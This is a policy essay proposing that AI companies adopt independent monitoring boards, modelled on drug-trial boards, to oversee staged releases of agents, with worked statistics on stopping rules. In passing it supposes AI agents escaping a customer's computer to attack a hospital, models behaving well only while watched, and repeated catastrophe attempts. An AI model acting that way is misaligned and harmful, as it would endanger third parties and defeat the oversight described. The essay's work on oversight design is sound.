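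Company-funded oversight raises the same conflict of interest in AI as in drug trials. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, as a drug company can shop for a friendly ethics board. Government appointment would not guarantee independence either. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that even tests by CAISI, a government body, are not independent of industry influence.

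The proposals would give reviewers more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors see the inside of models, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how little the auditor must take on trust. They recommend the second level for the most advanced companies and think the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Stix's board could review how staff were using a model every day, with software that flagged unusual activity and locked out anyone who broke the rules.

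Giving a monitoring board more access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that internal auditors pose less of a security risk than outside ones but are less independent. They suggest combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, who could see only what their task required.

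### What became of earlier boards

In March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders to discuss its AI work four times a year and publish a summary. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before anyone could judge the quality of its advice. A selection committee that consulted employees before choosing the members might have saved it.

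Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. It met formally twice a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. In the spring of 2022 a majority voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. That June, soon after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced without consulting the board that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, and the company paused the project.

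The resignations achieved what the vote had not, at least for a time, because the members could tell the public why they were leaving. Members of a drug trial's monitoring board usually can't do that. But the resignations left Axon with few board members. Later that year it set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, has been more stable. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays the board, so the company can't easily cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The board's decisions are binding, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other technology ethics board with that power. But restoring a post costs Meta very little, and a company might be much less willing to let outsiders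 hold back a product it had spent a billion dollars on.

Researchers who win a grant from Stanford University's AI institute must go through the university's Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. They describe the risks their project poses to society, explain how they would reduce them, and respond to a panel of academics from several fields. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, who created the review, reported on its first 41 proposals. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use (harmful applications of useful research), and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

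The researchers may have been polite, because their own colleagues ran the process and it controlled their grants. Still, a survey of applicants to ethics review boards seems unlikely to produce the same result. The panel's popularity may owe more to its advice on improving projects that the institute already wanted to fund than to its power over the money.

An AI company doesn't depend on grants, but it does depend on customers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. If a government buyer insists on an audit, or an insurer that has to cover AI risks asks for one, the company needs outside review to get the contract or the coverage.

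### A charter for an AI company

Suppose an AI company has built an agent that can operate its customers' computers, and agrees to a monitoring board. The board needs a staged release, since there is little to monitor if everyone gets the model on the same day. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes a developer giving more people access as evidence of safety builds up. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing small versions before the full one.

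The company and the board would agree on the charter before the first stage. It would name the members, perhaps a computer security specialist, someone who tests models, a statistician, and someone who knows how people come to harm online. It would also have to schedule more frequent meetings than a drug trial's board holds, typically one every six to twelve months, because major models appear about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. A company could hardly recruit new members for each model, so it would need a standing board, with fixed terms to keep members from growing too comfortable with the company.

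The charter would also set the thresholds for stopping. AI companies already publish thresholds for what a model can do in tests, but the board would need thresholds for what happens when people use it, such as how many serious incidents should halt the release. It would also need a fixed definition of "serious", so that nobody could loosen it after a rival released a better model. A separate committee, like the one that classifies possible heart attacks in a drug trial, could classify the agent's incidents without knowing whether the new or the old model was responsible.

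A single incident should halt a release if it is severe enough. Williams and Scurrell would act on the severity of incidents as well as their number. If an agent broke out of the customer's computer and attacked a hospital, the board should not have to wait for a second attack before halting the release.

The board would need closed sessions so that its members could talk without executives in the room. In a drug trial, closed sessions keep the sponsor from seeing the results, but an AI company runs the model, so it will see most incidents before the board does, and it has to see them to fix them. The board could also use closed sessions to hear from employees, since Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager had ignored a safety flaw could describe it to the members and leave before the company's representatives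 came in.

An independent analyst would prepare the figures, whereas in the plan by Stix and colleagues, the employees who test the model also write the report the board relies on. The analyst should hold the incident records from the start and have a budget for unplanned analyses, as Fleming and colleagues recommend for drug trials. To protect company secrets, she could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, one of the methods Brundage and colleagues suggest. An evaluator already working inside the company might be able to do this job.

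The FDA can ask for a monitoring board's minutes after a trial ends. American AI companies have no equivalent regulator, so the charter would have to name an agency or official, such as CAISI or a state attorney general, who could read the minutes at any time. Meta's Oversight Board circulates its minutes to members within a week but doesn't publish them. A good compromise would be to give that agency or official the full minutes and publish a short statement after each stage, with the board's recommendation and whether the company followed it. Outsiders could then count how often companies rejected the advice, which nobody can do for drug trials.

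The charter must also say what happens if the board doesn't answer. In some drug trials, researchers can't move to a higher dose until the board agrees, and the AI company could likewise need the board's agreement before each wider stage of release. If the board failed to meet, existing users would keep the model, but nobody new would get it. To stop a slow board from blocking a release for months, the charter could set a deadline for its answer and name substitute members who would step in if the board missed it.

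A company and its monitoring board also need a rule for who decides when they disagree. Sexton wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. The plan in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* lets any worried member of staff trigger a short halt, while longer ones need more senior approval. An AI company's charter could combine these ideas. A simple majority of the monitoring board could stop a release for two weeks, and the company could not overrule it. After that, the company's directors could resume the release, but only by a recorded vote with published reasons. This would give the board time to investigate without the company giving up control of its product indefinitely.

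The monitoring board should send its advice to the company's directors, not to the managers who have promised customers a launch date. Many companies would have to create a committee to receive it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of the 12 companies it rated had a risk committee or similar oversight at board level.

### A staged release, with numbers

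In this example, which uses invented figures, a company gives its new agent to 10,000 customers for four weeks. Judging by earlier models, it expects two serious incidents in that time, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or entering a system without permission. The board's charter requires it to halt the release if incidents reach a number that, at the expected rate, would be reached by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

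The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. When two incidents are expected, the probability of exactly nine is 0.1353 × 512 / 362,880, or about 0.00019. The board needs the probability of nine or more, so it adds the much smaller probabilities of ten, eleven and so on, for a total of about 0.00024.

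| Serious incidents | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.34% | 0.45% |
| 8 | 0.086% | 0.11% |
| 9 | 0.019% | 0.024% |

Eight or more incidents would happen by chance about once in 910 times, which is not quite rare enough to halt the release. Nine or more would happen by chance about once in 4,200 times, so the board halts the release at nine.

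The board can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm. Unlike the gap between the groups in the heart trial, a count of incidents never shrinks, so the chance of reaching nine at some point in the four weeks is the same as the chance of ending with nine or more.

If five incidents happened in the first week, when the company expected an average of 0.5, waiting for nine would be foolish. The charter could apply the same 1-in-1,000 test to the running total at the end of each week, which gives limits of five, six, seven and nine incidents after weeks one to four. A model exactly as safe as expected would have at most a 2-in-1,000 chance of reaching any of these limits.

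The rule rarely stops a safe model, but it often fails to stop a dangerous one. The next table shows the chance of a halt over the full four weeks if the true rate of incidents is higher than the company thinks, first using only the final limit of nine and then using a lower limit of six.

| Incidents to expect at the model's true rate | Chance of a halt at 9 | Chance of a halt at 6 |
|---|---|---|
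| 2 (as the company expected) | 0.02% | 1.7% |
| 4 (twice as many) | 2% | 21% |
| 6 (three times as many) | 15% | 55% |
| 10 (five times as many) | 67% | 93% |

With a limit of nine, a model that causes three times as many serious incidents as expected would pass 85% of the time. Haybittle and Peto's threshold for interim looks is one in 1,000, but medical boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm. A limit of six would wrongly halt about one safe release in 60, and each wrong halt would mean a few weeks' delay for a product that most customers don't have yet. For a first stage this small, six seems better.

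The calculation also treats the expected figure of two as certain. Suppose it came from a single earlier test, in which 10,000 customers used the old model for four weeks and had two incidents. If the models were equally safe, each of the 11 incidents in the two tests would be as likely to involve one model as the other, like 11 tosses of a coin. The chance that nine or more would involve the new model is 67 in 2,048, or about 3%, which is still a good reason to worry but is much higher than one in 4,200.

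The company could improve on this by copying the drug trial more closely and giving a random half of the customers the old model during the same four weeks. The board would then compare two similar groups instead of relying on the company's forecast about its own product.

Incidents may not be independent either. If someone posts a trick online for making the agent ignore its instructions, nine incidents in a weekend may have a single cause. The Poisson calculation would then exaggerate the evidence that the model is generally unsafe, but the board would still want to halt the release until the company had fixed the flaw.

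Even if the 10,000 customers in the first stage report no serious incidents, the true average could plausibly be as high as three every four weeks, which would mean 3,000 among 10 million customers. The expected average of two would mean 2,000. The limit of nine only tests whether the model is worse than the company predicted, so the charter has to specify separately whether the predicted harm is acceptable at full scale. The board would also need new limits for each stage and would have to allow for customers who never notice what the agent did.

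If the board halts the release, the company can switch the 10,000 customers back to the old model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar limited trial for agents that modify themselves, with criteria fixed in advance and a return to the previous version if the new one fails. But restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has done outside the system, such as sending an email or making a payment. The first stage should therefore limit the agent as well as the number of customers, for example by letting it read but not delete files, or by capping its number of actions. Before resuming the release, the company could have to give the board a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the fault is fixed and that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

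## Where does the comparison with medical research break down?

A monitoring board that halts a release after nine incidents can act only once those incidents have happened, and the worst things an AI model might do may not be preceded by smaller incidents. Meanwhile, calls to copy medicine have grown bolder. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, had already spoken of releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", though the White House soon softened his remark.

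Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation works under certain conditions. The regulator can identify exactly what the product is and which company is responsible for it, knows most of what can go wrong, can see that tests are taking place, and can punish a company that skips them. Monitoring boards and ethics review boards depend on much the same conditions. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI meets them yet, though they don't claim that it never could.

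### Counting the harm

In the heart pill trial, the two groups are alike and deaths are easy to count. An AI company can copy the control group by keeping some customers on the old model, and it would have harms to count too. Williams and Scurrell cite a tally of reported AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Nobody knows how many times people used AI in those years, so the tally can't be converted to a rate, but a company that runs its own model can count its sessions.

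When a drug causes harm, it usually harms the person who took it. If a customer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital is in neither the treatment group nor the control group, so the AI company has to trace each incident back to the session that caused it. The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts about a hundred times each through several models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. How the two compare depends on whether gibberish and missing refusals count as failures.

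These problems have solutions, but an absence of incidents is harder to interpret. Suppose a million sessions pass without a serious incident. If the true rate is p per session, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p) to the power of a million. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the company can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, n sessions without an incident rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975.

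A service with 100 million sessions a day could therefore go a million sessions without a serious incident and still cause up to 300 a day. The table shows how long it would take to rule out lower incident rates if each customer had ten sessions a day.

| Sessions without an incident | Excludes rates above | Time needed with 10,000 customers | Time needed with 10 million customers |
|---|---|---|---|
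| 1 million | 3 per million | 10 days | 15 minutes |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 82 years | 30 days |

Releasing the model to everyone is the fastest way to get strong evidence, but that evidence was supposed to justify the release.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the company notices every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the company notices only one incident in ten, a million sessions with no recorded incidents rule out only rates above 30 per million, rather than 3.

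The rule also assumes that sessions are independent and resemble future ones, but attackers change their methods when one fails. Laboratory tests have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero in AI developers' evaluation reports. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic was a count of tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each, so neither count can be used as n.

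Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients taking a heart pill suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and a million later users could suffer a thousand cases. Medicine can tolerate this because the cases come one at a time, and doctors can raise the alarm after the first dozen. The gravest AI risks, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic, might cause no deaths before the first disaster. A monitoring board would then have nothing to count and no advantage over anyone else, which is the most serious failure of the comparison.

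One repair is to count failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a policy under which a developer that observes a clear and competent attempt at catastrophe by one of its AI systems withdraws them all until reviewers approve a new safety case. An attempt could still succeed before the developer catches one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 45% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. A model that keeps trying will succeed before anyone catches it 5 times in 50, or 10% of the time. If the developer caught every failed attempt, the figure would fall to 5%.

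The Hugging Face attack shows that warnings can come before a catastrophe, though a charter would have to say whether an attack on one company was serious enough to count. Warnings also don't help if the first competent attempt succeeds, or if a model behaves well only while people are watching. Carpenter and Ezell add that people test for what they can already imagine. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

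A control group also supplies a standard, since the heart pill must at least do no worse than the placebo. A new AI model that is no worse than the old one could still be too dangerous if the old one was. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has done so for high-risk AI. In aviation, experts agreed on a standard of one in a billion. An AI board could not set such a standard alone, and a company that wrote one into its own charter would be choosing how its own work is judged.

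### People who never agreed

The heart patients signed a consent form and can leave the trial. An AI company's customers have at least accepted its terms, although few will have read them. Other people affected by AI have not agreed to any terms. Williams and Scurrell describe a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues, and a person whom an AI system falsely accused of crimes.

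An ethics review board is badly placed to protect people outside a study, because its job is to protect the participants. An AI committee that copied its rules exactly would check customers' consent forms but overlook the harm to a hospital that a customer's AI agent attacked.

The comparison holds up better for monitoring boards, since emergency research without consent is the only kind of trial for which the FDA requires one. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and tell the public about the trial. In medicine, then, lack of consent is a reason for independent monitoring, and the same reasoning seems sound for AI. The parallel is incomplete because emergency research must offer the patient some prospect of benefit, while a stranger whose bank account is emptied by an AI agent gets nothing from the agent's release.

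An AI charter could require the board to count harm to anyone and reserve a seat for someone who represents people who aren't customers. Compensation for those harmed would also help. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Taking a model back

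A model that customers reach over the internet can be recalled more completely than a drug, despite the common objection in the title of *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, the company had no way to check who was American, so it withdrew the model from everyone, as Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts. No customer could keep a copy of Fable, whereas some pills stay in people's homes after a drug recall.

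Nobody can recall published model weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft can make even an unreleased model impossible to recall. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf and nobody is likely to seize it for other uses, while a model that a company has decided not to release is still worth stealing.

A board that can only advise stopping is of little use once a model's weights are public. Publication should need the board's approval in advance, as a trial needs approval from an ethics review board. Before publishing the weights, the company could offer the model over the internet for some months and have testers try versions with the safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them after publication. This caution would burden researchers and small firms that rely on open models. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese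 developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He has a point about software flaws, which defenders with good tools can repair, but it is much harder to see how broad access would protect people from an engineered virus.

### Keeping up

The FDA warns that a monitoring board "may be impractical and of little value" if a trial enrols its patients quickly and follows them only briefly. Releasing an AI model to millions of people in a day is an extreme case of quick enrolment. Major models also appear only about 110 days apart, so a board that met as rarely as a drug trial's would often hold its first meeting after the model had been replaced.

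FDA's guidance also contains most of the answer. Sponsors can pause before each increase in dose, use an independent monitor who works faster than a committee, or appoint one board for all of a drug's trials. The AI equivalents are a staged release, an analyst who checks the figures daily and a standing board. They work only if the company accepts the pauses, which it may not do if a rival has just released a better model.

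An AI product also changes while the board is studying it, because the company keeps adjusting the model and the software around it. The heart pill is the same molecule in its third year as in its first. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They want every finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This seems right, and it would also give the company a reason to tell the board about changes promptly.

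Fast releases make slow harms harder to find. Williams and Scurrell note that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so no test before release can detect it. By the time it appears, the customer may be using the next model. A board could follow a sample of customers from one model to the next, as the Women's Health Initiative kept following its participants after they stopped taking their pills.

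Critics go further and say that review of any kind is too slow. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model often lasts. But the 10 to 15 years run from the drug's discovery to its registration, and most of that time is spent on research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that would take up to 30 days to test a frontier model before release, the same time the FDA has to object to a new trial. A month's delay matters when models follow one another so quickly, but it is far shorter than the drug timeline that critics cite.

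### What stands behind the board

A drug company depends on the FDA for more than its current trial. Carpenter and Ezell explain that new drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next product. Enforcement in medicine also has gaps. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26.

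An American AI company that ignored its board would face much weaker consequences than it would in medical research. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

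The federal government did stop Fable, but through an improvised process. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the FDA's process compares well with the one used for Fable, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would start after 18 months, long enough for about five generations of models.

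Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Requiring a judge's approval makes political abuse less likely. But a board that found an agent deleting customers' files at three times the expected rate would have no grounds for a case, and evidence is hardest to produce for the disasters the bill does cover.

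A rule could require a company to tell the Commerce Department within days when its board recommends stopping, and to publish its reply, much as drug sponsors must investigate whether to report their boards' safety warnings. This would give a board's advice more weight without a new licensing regime. It would not help with foreign developers, because the FDA can keep a Chinese drug out of American pharmacies, but Americans can download a Chinese model whose weights are public.

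### Who could serve

Members of an AI board would need to understand the most advanced models, have access to them and have no ties to any developer. Tech Policy Press reports that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

The FDA's advice against financial ties to a sponsor's direct competitors would also exclude more people in AI than in medicine. A cardiologist who advises a company that makes only diabetes drugs can still judge another company's heart drug. The large AI companies all compete with one another, so a researcher with shares in one has a conflict of interest at all the others.

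Government does not have many spare experts either. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, says in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody he knows in the Trump administration has worked on frontier AI. Officials hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the government's testing centre, CAISI, and fired him within days. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, which gives a sense of what serious supervision takes in another industry.

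Boards are small, though, so five companies with five-member boards would need 25 people, plus some substitutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, and none listed a frontier developer as an employer when it appeared in January 2026. Not all are technical experts, but a board also needs a statistician and someone who understands security. The pool is probably large enough to start with, if it stays independent. Ball was one of the 48, and *What Should Be Done* opens with a note that it does not express the views of OpenAI, which suggests that he has since acquired a tie to the company. Fixed terms, a ban on shares and a waiting period before members could join a developer would help keep members independent. Good pay would too, since the companies would be trying to hire the same people.

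### Would it be too cautious?

*Out of Control*'s main objection is that FDA delays kill people. The agency approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that such delays cost thousands of lives a year, and warns that an AI regulator would hold back tools that read scans or detect fraud. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* adds that officials might refuse a useful medical service on a hunch. Like ethics review boards, an AI board would also be blamed more for harm it allowed than for benefits it blocked, which would push it towards caution.

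The reply is that the harms differ in scale. Suppose a month's delay for extra testing leads to 100 deaths but reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers that chance by more than 0.01 percentage points. Customers also keep the old model in the meantime, so they lose only a month of the improvement.

A nervous board could use the scale argument to delay every model repeatedly, because nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 reduction in risk. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule. The scale argument also doesn't apply to ordinary harms, such as bad homework help. A board that demanded review for those would repeat the mistake ethics boards made with oral historians.

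A board could also become too cautious because it sees only evidence of harm, like a monitoring board whose charter limits it to safety data. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* criticises the lack of clear evidence of AI's specific benefits and argues that developers should supply it. The institute favours stricter regulation, but such evidence would also help a company argue against a needless delay.

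Some of Out of Control's other objections apply to a government licence but hardly at all to a company's own board. It argues that requiring permission to release a model would restrict speech in advance, contrary to the First Amendment, but the amendment limits the government, not a committee that a company sets up by contract. It also expects paperwork to favour large firms, though Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups, and the rules in the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

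Ball's complaint about the present American arrangement is harder to answer. He accepts that the risks are serious but thinks officials without a standard will refuse whenever a company asks to release a strong model to the public. A company's board would be tempted to do the same. The best protection is probably to limit what the board can block. It could have a veto over steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, and over the few capabilities that might kill thousands of people. On everything else it could advise, publish its advice and leave the company responsible for the result.
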